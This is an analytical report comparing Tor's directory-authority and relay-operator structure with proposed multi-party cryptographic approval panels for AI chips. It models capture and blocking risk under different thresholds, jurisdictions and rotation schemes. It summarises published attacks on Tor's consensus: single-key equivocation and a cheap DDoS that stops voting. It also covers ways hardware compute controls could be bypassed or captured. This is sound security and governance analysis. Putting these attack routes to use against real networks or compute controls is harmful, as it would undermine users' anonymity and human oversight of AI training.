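These country figures are out of date, particularly for the Netherlands, where nothingtohide.nl has all its relays. By October 2026, that operator alone had a larger share of exit weight than the whole country had in 2021.

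### One large operator or one large host

In December 2025, relay operators argued about whether it was worse for many relays to share a hosting company or an operator. The argument began with Hetzner's monitoring of network traffic. The operator 1AEO objected that such monitoring could mistake Tor's normal attempts to reconnect after an outage for abuse, and that it created records that somebody could later analyse or demand. Another operator, Chris Enkidu-6, replied that Hetzner hosted 407 relays while 1AEO controlled around 750, and asked which was the bigger security risk.

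A third operator, forest, defended 1AEO by arguing that being able to match traffic is different from being willing to do it. If a company offered to alert a relay operator to anything suspicious in exchange for detailed traffic data and a fee, forest argued, the operator would be more likely to report the offer than to sign a contract. Tor at 1AEO, in *Netscan Hetzner*, added that it kept no traffic logs and that relay counts alone were a poor measure of risk because Tor also takes families and weights into account.

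That defence is strongest when the risk is someone matching the two ends of an ordinary circuit. 1AEO runs no exits, so it can't be at both ends of a circuit to a normal website, even if its family declaration fails. Hetzner's customers run both guards and exits, and they have no reason to declare each other as family. The subnet rule keeps only some of their relays out of the same circuit. Hetzner also hosts many websites, so it can be at the far end of a circuit even if it doesn't host the exit relay.

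The comparison is less favourable to 1AEO in other respects. Any traffic records it kept would be more useful than a host's, and outsiders can't check that it keeps none. Circuits for onion services don't have to follow the family rule. One operator is also a single target for a court order or an intruder. A hosting company can likewise receive a court order covering all its customers' relays, but an intruder who steals one customer's passwords doesn't get the others'. By October 2026, 1AEO had grown to 1,014 relays, 1,006 of them in the United States.

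Hetzner probably poses the greater risk of traffic correlation, and 1AEO probably poses the greater risk that one compromised administrator exposes many users' guards. Neither risk depends on bad intentions. SURF, a Dutch network, came to carry much of Tor's exit traffic because a charity added relays that connect through it.

The Tor Project does not appear to have set a maximum number of relays or share of weight for one operator. Its Network Health team vets large operators, according to Tor at 1AEO, though 1AEO has an interest in saying so. The authorities' limit of eight relays per internet address is weak because an operator can rent more addresses, and 1AEO had 1,007 in October 2026.

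## Where joint keyholders sit today: Tor's directory authorities and AI compute

Tor's directory authorities are already joint keyholders. They sign the hourly list of relays that every client uses, and they can remove a suspicious relay by leaving it off. Nine authorities vote, and clients accept a list if at least five have signed it. An attacker therefore needs five keys to publish its own list (capture) and five to stop any list from appearing (blocking). The two numbers are equal because the threshold is a bare majority of an odd number of authorities.

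### How the authorities vote

Tor clients once downloaded a separate statement from each authority. *Voting on the Tor Directory System* (Mathewson, 2006) proposed replacing these with a single signed list, partly because clients holding different statements had different views of the network. Tor adopted this scheme, in which a client trusts a list if more than half of the authorities it recognises have signed it.

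Voting starts ten minutes before each list is due and has four rounds of 150 seconds, according to *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* by Luo, Bhat and colleagues. Each authority first sends the others its vote, which describes every relay it knows about. It then asks for any votes it has missed. In the third round, it combines the votes under fixed rules, signs the result and sends out its signature. In the last round, it collects any missing signatures.

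Five authorities must sign a list, but fewer can influence what is on it. Under the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*, a relay needs votes from more than half of all the authorities, so an absent authority counts as a "no". If four of the nine are offline, any one of the remaining five can exclude a relay by not voting for it.

For labels such as the one that marks bad exits, Tor counts only the authorities that vote on that label. Mathewson saw in 2006 that this gave attackers a reason to disable authorities whose votes they disliked. Suppose five authorities vote on bad exits, and three of them label a relay as bad. If an attacker takes two of those three offline, only one of the remaining three authorities supports the label, so the relay loses it.

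A relay's consensus weight determines how often clients choose it. If at least three directory authorities have measured the relay, its weight is the median of their measurements. In October 2026, seven of the nine authorities measured bandwidth, according to *Directory Authorities by Network Health*, a page run by Nothing to Hide, Tor's largest exit operator. If four of those seven colluded, they could give a relay almost any weight, and the honest authorities would sign the resulting list because it followed the rules. Four authorities are too few to make a list valid on their own, but they could send much of Tor's traffic to an attacker's relays until somebody noticed the strange votes.

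Changes to the list's format, such as the one for family certificates, need seven of the nine authorities, so three can block them.

### Who holds Tor's keys

The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* suggests having about ten authorities, enough to survive individual failures but few enough to coordinate. The authorities decide together whom to add or remove. Only a small minority may work for the Tor Project or sit on its board, so that the organisation can't use the authorities to unmask users.

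The table combines Nothing to Hide's October data with the contacts in Nothing to Hide's *View Flag Details* from May 2026:

| Authority | Contact | Network | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| bastet | stefani | Riseup | United States |
| dannenberg | Andreas Lehner | Chaos Computer Club | Germany |
| dizum | sabotage.net | Sabotage LLC | Netherlands |
| faravahar | Sina Rabbani | Hurricane Electric | United States |
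| gabelmoo | Sebastian Hahn | German research network | Germany |
| longclaw | Riseup | Koumbit | Canada |
| maatuska | Linus Nordberg | A Swedish digital rights association | Sweden |
| moria1 | Roger Dingledine | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States |
| tor26 | Peter Palfrader | conova | Austria |

No single country has five of Tor's directory authorities, but the United States and Germany together have five, as do the member states of the European Union. The EU's e-Evidence rules don't obviously give one government power over the EU's five, because a signing key isn't user data and the authorities have no information about what Tor's users do.

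Counting servers by country also misses some connections. Riseup, an American collective that provides email and other services to activists, runs longclaw on another organisation's network in Canada. It also runs the network that connects bastet, which has a different operator. The United States has three authorities on its territory, but it might also be able to pressure a fourth, longclaw, through Riseup. Riseup holds one key and can also disconnect bastet, but that doesn't let it sign as bastet.

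Software is a more obvious common cause. All nine authorities run the original Tor program rather than Arti, its newer replacement, and eight run it on Linux. On 17 October, five were running the same release. A serious flaw in that release could have given an attacker control of a majority without any government's help.

The Tor Project's older, informal *authority policy* recommended a mix of countries, jurisdictions, operating systems, internet providers and Tor versions. It accepted small groups of authorities sharing a country or operating system, as long as no group approached half of the total. By that standard, the authorities are diverse enough in country but not in operating system. The current expectations acknowledge that so few authorities can't be diverse in every way.

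Tor's developers also have power over the keyholders, because the software comes with a list of the authorities it trusts. A new release can replace any or all of them. Users don't have to install it, and outsiders can check that the Tor Browser they download matches its published source code. But most people will probably accept an ordinary update.

### The seizure warning of 2014

On 19 December 2014, the Tor Project warned that somebody might try to disable the network within days by seizing directory authorities. Roger Dingledine, writing as arma (2014) in *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*, didn't say who was behind the plan. He explained in the comments that the developers had first intended to keep quiet and hope nothing happened. On 31 December, the Tor Project's *Tor Weekly News* (2014) reported that the threat had not materialised. It isn't clear whether the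 publicity deterred anyone or whether there had ever been a serious plan.

The comments also explain that if police had seized four of the nine servers, the other five could have continued to publish the list, but seizing a fifth would have stopped publication.

Capture would have been harder, because the police would have had to extract working signing keys from five servers, and the operators had recently taken steps to prevent this. Each authority has a long-term key, which its operator keeps offline, and a temporary signing key on the server. With five signing keys, the police could have signed a list of their own relays and tried to trick users into switching to it. They still wouldn't have learned what anyone had done on Tor before the seizure.

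In theory, capture and blocking both require five authorities, but seizing a server helps much more with blocking because it takes the authority offline even if nobody can extract the key.

If police had seized even one authority, arma expected to release a new version of Tor that didn't trust it. Otherwise an attacker could collect keys one at a time. An attacker with one key needs four more. Once clients stop trusting that key, eight authorities remain and a majority is still five, so the attacker needs five new keys. The update doesn't make blocking harder, because disabling four of the remaining eight would still leave too few to approve the list. The update also protects only people who install it.

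The older policy required operators to fight any demand to tamper with their servers or, if they couldn't, to shut down and tell the Tor Project. An attempt to capture a key would then remove only one vote, which Tor can easily survive. On 13 November 2026, the Tor Project's monitoring page showed a list with eight signatures, without bastet's. But if five operators shut down in protest, they would stop the network they were trying to protect.

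### When one key was enough

Luo, Bhat and colleagues found that an attacker could capture Tor's directory with one authority's key instead of the intended five, because the voting protocol didn't check whether each authority had sent everyone the same vote.

Suppose the eight honest authorities are split four to four over whether to list a relay, and an attacker controls the ninth. The attacker sends a "yes" vote to the four in favour and a "no" vote to the four against. Each group counts a majority for its own view and signs its own version of the list. The attacker signs both versions, so each has five valid signatures. The attacker can then let one version become public and give the other to a chosen user.

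A disagreement over one relay wouldn't expose anybody, but the researchers found other flaws that let the attacker add hostile relays to the secret version. Nobody can tell from the archives whether this ever happened, because the public version would look normal except for some missing signatures.

The researchers reported the problem in April 2022. In August 2023 Tor adopted their monitor, which collects the list from every authority and looks for conflicts. The monitor can only reveal an attack. The researchers also proposed a new voting protocol that would prevent one. A threshold of five offers little protection if an attacker can get honest keyholders to sign different things without their noticing.

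### Stopping the vote without any keys

An attacker can also block Tor's list without controlling any of the authorities. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with so much traffic that it can't do its normal work. The authorities exchange votes during the first five minutes of the process. If an attacker floods five of them for that time, the other four have only their own votes, which are too few to produce a list.

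The researchers estimated that with 8,000 relays in the network, an authority needs about 10 megabits per second to exchange votes in time. If its connection can carry 250 megabits per second, the attacker has to fill the other 240. At the going rate for hired attacks, they estimated that flooding five authorities for five minutes costs about 7.4 cents, and doing it every hour for a month costs $53.28.

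The researchers tested the attack only in a simulation, by restricting the bandwidth of five authorities. The 250-megabit figure comes from a report about one authority, so the true cost could be quite different. But even if every authority had a connection ten times as fast, the attack would cost only about $550 a month by the same calculation.

They also wrote that clients stop using a list three hours after the authorities generate it, which would make Tor fail quickly. But according to the Tor Project's *Client operation*, a client that can't get a new list will generally use its old one for another 24 hours. The attacker would therefore have to spoil every vote for about 27 hours to stop existing users, which would cost about $2 at 7.4 cents a vote.

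At least one attack of this kind has happened. In January 2021, a flood of requests for the list pushed one authority's traffic above 400 megabits per second, and the authorities couldn't produce a new list for several hours.

Luo and colleagues proposed a protocol that would let the authorities finish voting when their connections recovered, instead of giving up at a fixed deadline. But their protocol could withstand only two dishonest or broken authorities out of nine, while the current design is meant to withstand four. The researchers told the Tor Project about the attack in December 2024 and had received no direct reply when they published the paper.

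### Proposals for AI chips

No comparable group appears to hold joint keys over AI compute today, but researchers have proposed one in some detail. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways to give each AI chip a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip and could stop it from breaking certain rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests. One promising option is to modify the part that connects the chip to a network, which other companies may be able to do without the chip's manufacturer.

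In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say the keyholders, which they call approvers, would probably be major states or groups of states. A bloc of smaller states might share one key. The factory would install the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor, which would accept new rules only if the right approvers had signed them.

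The keyholders discussed so far would approve individual jobs, whereas these approvers would sign changes to the rules. They would make far fewer decisions, but each one would affect every chip in the system. An attacker who captured their keys could loosen the rules everywhere with one update. If the attacker captured a panel that approves jobs instead, they would have to submit each job separately, which would give other people more chances to notice.

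The rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. A chip without current rules would lock itself. This means that an approver could do a lot of damage just by refusing to sign, and Aarne and Petrie suggest different thresholds for different decisions. With five approvers, their suggestions would work out as follows:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Keys needed for capture | Keys needed for blocking |
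|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | All 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| License a chip to operate | Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring everyone's signature for new rules makes abuse difficult, because a group of states can't impose rules on the others. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether to act on it. If extensions needed everyone's signature too, a single approver could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. The danger would be greatest if that approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's and keep using its own.

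A majority rule for extensions prevents one approver from doing this, but it doesn't always prevent two. With only three approvers, two could refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie point out that some people might welcome this leverage, for example as a way to make a reluctant state share the benefits of AI.

Letting any one approver extend the rules would remove the leverage but create a way to cheat. An approver could publicly sign stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Tor's voting flaw was similar, because a client that received the secret list couldn't detect that most users had a different one.

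Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting documents. They leave the details to future research. Chips could also prove to outsiders which rules they were using, but a government could secretly run chips that it claimed to have lost.

### Votes, vetoes and national representatives

The main alternative is to let any k of n votes change the rules. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might negotiate a vote. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this without a veto, because the other voters could combine to slow the chips or models that one state relied on.

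They say a state would need n − k votes for a veto, but it would need n − k + 1. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state with two votes couldn't stop the other five from passing a rule.

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving a state's votes to several independent representatives. They expect governments to press their representatives to vote together. Five representatives from five ministries may therefore be worth little more than one keyholder with five votes.

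Letting chips fall back to a basic set of permanent rules could limit the damage from a deadlock. These rules would always allow small computations, which would also stop a hostile group of approvers from controlling everything people did with their chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### Which parts exist

Some of the components already exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security hardware, and seL4 is a small, open-source core for operating systems. Companies also sell tamper-resistant hardware with some of the features the proposal needs. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial products usually defend against weaker attackers than a state, and that rival governments would worry about hidden backdoors. There is still no agreed design and no international body to supervise it. When production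 began, almost all of the world's AI chips would still lack the new controls.

Someone who could tamper with chips at the factory might bypass all the approvers at once, by adding a key or weakening the part that checks signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest having inspectors from several countries at each factory and testing about one chip in 1,000 in detail.

If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered chips and the tests never missed one, sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would fall to about 10%. Sampling may deter someone who needs thousands of chips to train a model, but it's much weaker against someone who wants to steal a model, since a single altered chip may be enough.

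Rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two agreed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless by itself unless the blocs colluded. However, either bloc could lock the chip by making its processor disagree. Both would also have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build an enclosure, with one inside the other.

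### Who can put pressure on chips and keys

Aarne and Petrie note that no state can produce the most advanced AI chips on its own. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC makes most of those in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. A government with power over one of these companies could restrict the supply of new or replacement chips, but that power wouldn't let it sign a job for chips already installed elsewhere.

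Governments have more direct influence through cloud companies. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American, and they run data centres in many countries. If a keyholder in Brazil stores a readable copy of a key with one of these companies, the United States may be able to get it under the CLOUD Act without asking Brazil.

A government order for data is less useful if the company has only an encrypted copy of the key, or keeps the key in hardware that won't release it. The government would then have to make somebody use the key, which is a different legal demand. It might still be able to make the company close the keyholder's account, which would remove that keyholder's vote but wouldn't let the government cast it.

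Conflicting orders can also make a key unusable. If a company storing a key were caught between two countries' laws, as OVHcloud was over Canada's demand for customer data, it might well do nothing until the courts settled the matter. The keyholder might then be unable to use the key, even though neither government had captured it.

Emergency production laws apply to whoever owns the machines. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put certain government contracts ahead of other work, so a company could have to give the government its computing time even if no keyholder had agreed. The company could switch off the approval rule if it were only a setting in the company's software. If the chips themselves checked the signatures, the company would need either the keyholders' help or a way to break the hardware, and it is less clear that such a law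 could force a company to break the hardware.

### One keyholder, several governments

A keyholder's nationality is therefore a poor guide to who can influence the key. Suppose Maja is a Swedish citizen who lives in Toronto and works for a British university. An American cloud company stores her key in Ireland, and the chips she helps control are in Norway.

| Connection | Government | What it might do |
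|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Sweden | Threaten her with penalties, which may mean little unless she returns |
| Residence | Canada | Arrest her, search her home or order her to stop signing |
| Employer | United Kingdom | Press the university to replace her, if the key belongs to her job |
| Key storage | United States and Ireland | Order the company to hand over the key, or seize the hardware that stores it |
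| Controlled chips | Norway | Seize the chips or cut off their power |

Canada is probably best placed to stop Maja from signing, and the United States may be best placed to copy her key. The British government might be able to get someone more cooperative appointed in her place. Norway can stop every job without influencing any keyholder, but it can't run its own jobs unless it defeats the controls on the chips. Possessing the chips would give it time to try.

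A government can also have influence over more keyholders than a count of any one kind of tie suggests. For example, a group might have seven keyholders of seven nationalities and a threshold of five. One lives in the United States, two others work for American companies, and two more store their keys with American cloud providers. Counting by residence, employer or storage alone would link at most two keyholders to the United States, but it has a way to put pressure on five, enough to meet the threshold.

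That would be enough for capture if it could get a valid signature from all five. If it could copy the two keys in the cloud but only stop the other three people from signing, it would be three keys short of capture, though it could still block every job.

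## What the evidence implies for drawing AI keyholders

Nobody has yet run a panel of keyholders for AI compute, so there is no record of how one fails. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips could require several states' approval before a large new training run. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware-based ways of governing AI by how close they are to use, and gave joint cryptographic control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative". The open questions include how to choose the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond.

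The evidence from Tor bears on both questions, but applying it to AI keyholders is inference. The risks in the worked examples are invented, so they can be used to compare arrangements but not to estimate how safe a real panel would be.

### Watching a circuit and using a key

An attacker can compromise a Tor circuit just by watching it, but to compromise a panel, the attacker has to use or withhold its keys. A carrier that watches Alice's connection to her guard needs nobody's cooperation and leaves no trace. Signing is a deliberate act, so a keyholder whose government orders her to sign can refuse, stall, resign or warn the others. If she signs, there is a record of what she approved.

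Some of the findings about Tor therefore don't apply to AI keyholders. Nithyanand and colleagues estimated that the user's own state could see both ends of 85% of circuits, but seeing a keyholder's internet traffic doesn't let a state sign with her key. Perry's main objection to Tor's path restrictions, that they help attackers discover a user's guard, matters for keyholders only if their identities are secret.

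Theft removes much of the difference, because someone who copies a key doesn't need the keyholder's consent. This happened in 2022 to Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Money could leave Ronin only if five of its nine validators signed, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, an attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, used that access to get into the company's systems, and took control of all four validators.

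The fifth signature came from a validator run by a separate body, Axie DAO. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf, to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it in March 2022. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

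The forged withdrawals were recorded immediately, but nobody noticed them for six days. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the company found out only when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A misused signature is easier to detect than a tapped cable, but only if somebody is looking. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses joint control of AI chips, recommends recording every licence and enforcement action in tamper-evident logs that independent auditors can inspect. For AI compute, an alarm after six days could be too late, since nobody can recall a stolen model or undo a finished training run. A compulsory delay between approving a job and starting it would probably help more than a log alone.

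The Tor findings that carry over to AI keyholders are about who controls what, because they hold regardless of what the attacker does with that control. *Pirateship* (2026), a design for shared ledgers on tamper-resistant cloud hardware, applies the same reasoning to computers. It counts failures by platform instead of by machine because, although machines mostly crash independently, a flaw in the hardware they share can compromise all of them together.

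### Nine keys and a threshold of five

A panel with the same numbers as Ronin and Tor's directory authorities would have nine keys, and an adversary would need five of them either to capture the panel or to block it.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of nine keys. The chance of controlling exactly j of them is C(9, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(9−j), where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of nine. For five keys this is 126 × 0.00001 × 0.6561, or 0.083%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine keys gives a 0.089% chance of controlling at least five, about 1 in 1,100.

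In another arrangement, three keys are in each of three jurisdictions. Each government has a 10% chance of turning hostile, a hostile government controls every key on its territory, and hostile governments work together. Each key still has a 10% chance of being compromised. One government controls only three keys, so capture requires at least two hostile governments. The chance that exactly two turn hostile is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. The total risk of capture is 2.8%, 31 times the risk with independent keys.

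Governments can also influence one another. Suppose a hostile government has an even chance of winning over each of the other two through a treaty, a trade deal or a threat. It needs only one of them. The chance that exactly one government turns hostile on its own is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 24.3%, and in three-quarters of those cases it wins over at least one other. That adds 18.2 percentage points, for a total of 21%.

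Part of this increase comes from the higher risk to each key, now about 19%. But nine independent keys with that risk would give only a 1.5% chance of capture, so most of the 21% comes from keys being compromised together. If the other two governments always made the same decision, the total would be 15%.

Shared storage has a similar effect even if the keyholders have nothing else in common. Suppose the nine keys are independent again, with a 10% risk each, but one provider stores five of them and another stores four. Each provider has an independent 5% chance of failing in a way that gives the attacker every key it stores. Capture can happen in three ways:

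- The provider with five keys fails (5%), which is enough by itself.
- Only the provider with four keys fails (4.75%), and the attacker also gets at least one of the other five keys (41%). Together these have a 1.9% chance.
- Neither provider fails (90.25%), and the attacker gets five keys one by one (0.089%). Together these have a 0.08% chance.

The total is 7.0%. Three providers with three keys each would reduce it to 2.3%, and nine separate providers would reduce it to 0.5%.

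Blocking has the same odds as capture in all these examples, because it also takes five keys and because whoever controls a key can either use it or withhold it. Raising the threshold to seven breaks that symmetry. Capture then takes seven keys and blocking takes three:

| Arrangement | 5 of 9: capture, and also blocking | 7 of 9: capture | 7 of 9: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent keys | 0.09% | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
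| Three jurisdictions with three keys each | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| The same, with an even chance of winning over each other government | 21% | 8.2% | 27% |
| Two providers, storing five and four keys | 7.0% | 0.5% | 15% |

Ronin moved further in this direction. Fortune (2022) reported after the theft that Ronin would require eight of nine signatures. Under that rule, withholding two signatures is enough to block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis, which controlled four keys at the time of the theft, could have stopped every withdrawal. Anyone who knocked its servers offline could have done the same. Ronin's post-mortem also set a target of 21 validators within three months.

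Even with a five-of-nine threshold, blocking is probably the greater risk in practice, since a power cut, an arrest or a travel ban is enough to stop a keyholder from taking part.

### Keeping a panel or drawing a new one

A scheme could draw its keyholders at random from a larger pool of eligible people or organisations, so that nobody could pick a friendly panel. Its designers would then have to decide how often to draw new ones.

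If an attacker secretly controls a fifth of a large pool, it will hold at least five seats on 2.0% of random panels of nine. If one panel handles 50 jobs, the attacker has a 2% chance of controlling every decision and otherwise controls none. With a fresh panel for each job, its chance of controlling at least one decision is 63% (1 − (1 − 0.0196)^50).

On average, about one in 50 decisions is captured either way. A fixed panel therefore has no advantage if the harm adds up from job to job, but it is much safer if one bad approval could be catastrophic, for example by letting someone train a dangerous model. In *Better guard rotation parameters*, Dingledine (2011) gives the same reason for Tor clients to keep their guards.

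Fresh draws are most dangerous when the attacker can trigger them. Tor Project's *Detecting route manipulation by Guard nodes (Path Bias)* describes hostile guards that break circuits unless the exit is also hostile, so the client keeps trying. In the extreme case, an attacker with a tenth of the network's capacity could identify the users behind a tenth of connections, instead of a hundredth.

A badly designed panel would have the same flaw. Suppose all nine members must take part, and the scheme draws a new panel if anyone drops out. The attacker's members can then drop out of every panel they don't control. The only panels that reach a decision are the 13.4% with no hostile members and the 2.0% that the attacker has captured. The attacker therefore controls 2.0 of every 15.4 decisions, or 13%, while still holding a fifth of the pool.

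Treating silence as a refusal would prevent this. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to protect messages between AI agents. The sender transmits each message over several routes, and the receiver accepts a version only if more than half of all the routes deliver it. Silent routes still count toward the total, so delaying some routes can't lower the number needed. A refusal would also have to be final. If the proposer could resubmit a rejected job to ten new panels, the attacker would have an 18% chance of controlling at least one.

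Replacing individual keyholders who don't respond has its own risks. Lun and colleagues warn that if a system drops routes that time out, an attacker can slow an honest route until it times out. This suggests that an attacker could keep flooding an honest keyholder's connection until the panel replaced her with someone from a pool the attacker had already infiltrated.

The case for rotation is that attackers can also wait until a panel is in place and then target its members. Kadianakis and Perry (2015), in *Defending Against Guard Discovery Attacks using Vanguards*, point out that an attacker who discovers a guard can then hack or coerce it. In *Raise our guard rotation period*, asn (2015) passed on a colleague's view that keeping guards for nine months, as the Tor Project was considering, would make certain attacks much more plausible.

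How often to rotate depends on which of these the attacker finds easier. Suppose that each sitting keyholder has a 2% chance per month of falling under the attacker's control and staying there, and that some share of the pool is already hostile. The table gives the chance that the attacker captures a five-of-nine panel at some point in five years:

| Length of each panel's term | No hostile candidates in the pool | 5% hostile | 20% hostile |
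|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| One year | 13% | 24% | 69% |
| One month | 0.002% | 0.9% | 81% |

If almost nobody in the pool is hostile, short terms are much better because the attacker has little time to compromise any member. But if a fifth of the pool is hostile, monthly panels are worse than yearly ones because each draw is another chance to get five hostile members. No term length makes a badly infiltrated pool safe, so careful vetting should come before frequent rotation.

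Tor's developers faced the same two threats when they designed extra protection for onion services. One message on the Tor Project's mailing list outlined a chain of three relays. The first, nearest the service, would be kept for six months or more and the second for a few weeks. The third, which was the most exposed, would be kept for only a few hours, so an attacker would have little time to work on it. A panel has no such chain, but it could replace a few members at a time so that no single draw decides every seat.

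### Declarations and audits

The simplest rule is to ask candidates about their employers, funders and key storage, and to reject panels whose members have too much in common. Tor's family rule also relies on self-declaration, and KAX17 evaded it by not declaring its relays as a family.

Declarations would be somewhat more useful for keyholders than for Tor relays. Tor can do little to an anonymous operator who omits a relay from a family declaration, but whoever runs a scheme with named keyholders could remove or sue one who lied. That still wouldn't deter an attacker that needed only one approval.

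Software can't fill the gap. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a three-signer threshold scheme for controlling AI agents, using 1,000 simulated decisions for each of seven situations. The scheme rejected attempts to count one signer's key twice. But a check like this compares keys rather than people, so it would accept two keys that the same person had registered under different names.

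Audits should work much better for keyholders than for Tor, because a panel might have only nine members, all of whom have agreed to scrutiny, while Tor lets thousands of volunteers join anonymously. An auditor could check who owns each organisation, where it stores its key, who can reset its passwords and who may sign on its behalf. An audit of Ronin that covered permissions still in force would have found that Sky Mavis could obtain five signatures.

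An audit would still miss some ties. Lun and colleagues give the example of two cloud providers that both resell a third company's infrastructure. They consider it an open problem to measure how independent such providers are, and their own experiments ran every route through one shared system. Audits also go out of date, as Sun and colleagues' measurements of Tor's routes did within three weeks.

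Keyholders may also rely on the same AI model to assess proposed jobs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that vote on whether to allow an action, warns that models from one family can make identical mistakes because they share training data or weaknesses. Even different families may share some training sources. By inference, nine independent people who ask one model whether a training run is safe could all approve the same dangerous job, and an attacker who could fool that model wouldn't need to control any keys.

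The auditor is another possible common cause, because an attacker who corrupts a single agency that vets everyone can fill the pool with the attacker's own candidates. Two auditors from rival blocs, each able to reject a candidate, would make that harder, but they could also reject each other's candidates until nobody was left.

### Caps on each bloc and provider

Caps limit the damage from ties that an audit has found. Lun and colleagues prove that their system is secure against the loss of any one provider or administrative domain only if each carries less than half of the routes. Five routes can survive the failure of any one provider if three providers carry two, two and one of them, but not if one provider carries all five.

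For a k-of-n panel, every bloc and every provider needs to stay below both k and n − k + 1. Otherwise it can capture or block the panel alone. The limit falls quickly as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Keys needed to block | Most keys one bloc can hold without being able to capture or block | Most keys per bloc if no two blocs together may capture or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
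| 6 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 1 | Impossible |

Sky Mavis had four of Ronin's nine keys, which complied with the basic cap, but one forgotten permission was enough to defeat the cap. The stricter cap in the last column allows for one such mistake, but it requires at least five blocs for a five-of-nine panel and nine for a six-of-nine or seven-of-nine panel.

A cap's effectiveness also depends on how it defines a bloc. Country rules did little for Tor in Edman and Syverson's tests, and counting keyholders by passport would probably help just as little. A better rule would count every key that a government could reach through residence, employers, storage or its close allies. If most keyholders used the big American cloud companies, nearly any panel would exceed the cap for the United States, unless the keys were in hardware that the companies couldn't operate.

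Blocs other than governments also need a cap. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. It recommends sharing frontier systems among several stakeholders and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. By inference, an AI company's staff, contractors and major investors should count as one bloc, even if they live in different countries.

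### Reserved seats

A cap sets a maximum for each bloc, while a reserved seat guarantees a minimum. Reserved seats could make a panel more representative, but an attacker can also see from them where to put its candidates.

Suppose one seat is reserved for a small country with a single eligible institution, and an attacker sets up three more that meet the requirements. A random draw among the four gives the attacker a 75% chance of the seat. If the seat were open to a worldwide pool of 400 candidates, those three institutions would have a 0.75% chance. Wan and colleagues found the same weakness in Tor clients that favoured guards in certain places.

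The danger grows if an attacker does this for several seats. With five such seats on a five-of-nine panel, 15 planted candidates would give the attacker a 0.75^5, or 24%, chance of winning all five. If the scheme instead drew all nine seats from one pool of 400 that included the same 15, the attacker's chance of winning at least five would be about 1 in 240,000.

Tight caps can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A pool might have 80 honest candidates from two large blocs and one candidate from each of 20 small states, with an attacker controlling ten of those 20. An unrestricted draw would give the attacker five or more of nine seats about 0.035% of the time. If each large bloc could have only two seats, at least five would have to go to the small states. With exactly five, the attacker would win all of them 1.6% of the time, about 46 times as often. The cap limits the power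 of the large blocs but makes it easier to take over the panel through the small states.

A scheme could fill a seat reserved for a region only if that region had a minimum number of independently audited candidates, and otherwise open the seat to a wider region. It could also limit how much any rule raises a candidate's chance of selection above its chance in an open draw, as some proposals for Tor do with guards. Neither measure would help if the attacker controlled most of the region's genuine institutions.

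### When wider spreading makes things worse

The case for caps seems to favour as many blocs as possible if they have little influence over one another. When four blocs hold two of the nine keys each and a fifth holds one, capture takes three blocs. If each bloc has a 10% chance of turning hostile and can't influence the others, the risk of capture is 0.9%, compared with 2.8% for three blocs with three keys each.

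However, if any hostile government has a 50% chance of winning over each of the others, the risk is 31% with five blocs and 21% with three, because with five there are more governments that might turn hostile and each has more potential partners. In this example, five blocs are safer than three only if the chance of winning over another government is below about 17%. Close allies should therefore usually count as one bloc, since counting them separately makes a panel look more diverse without making it much safer.

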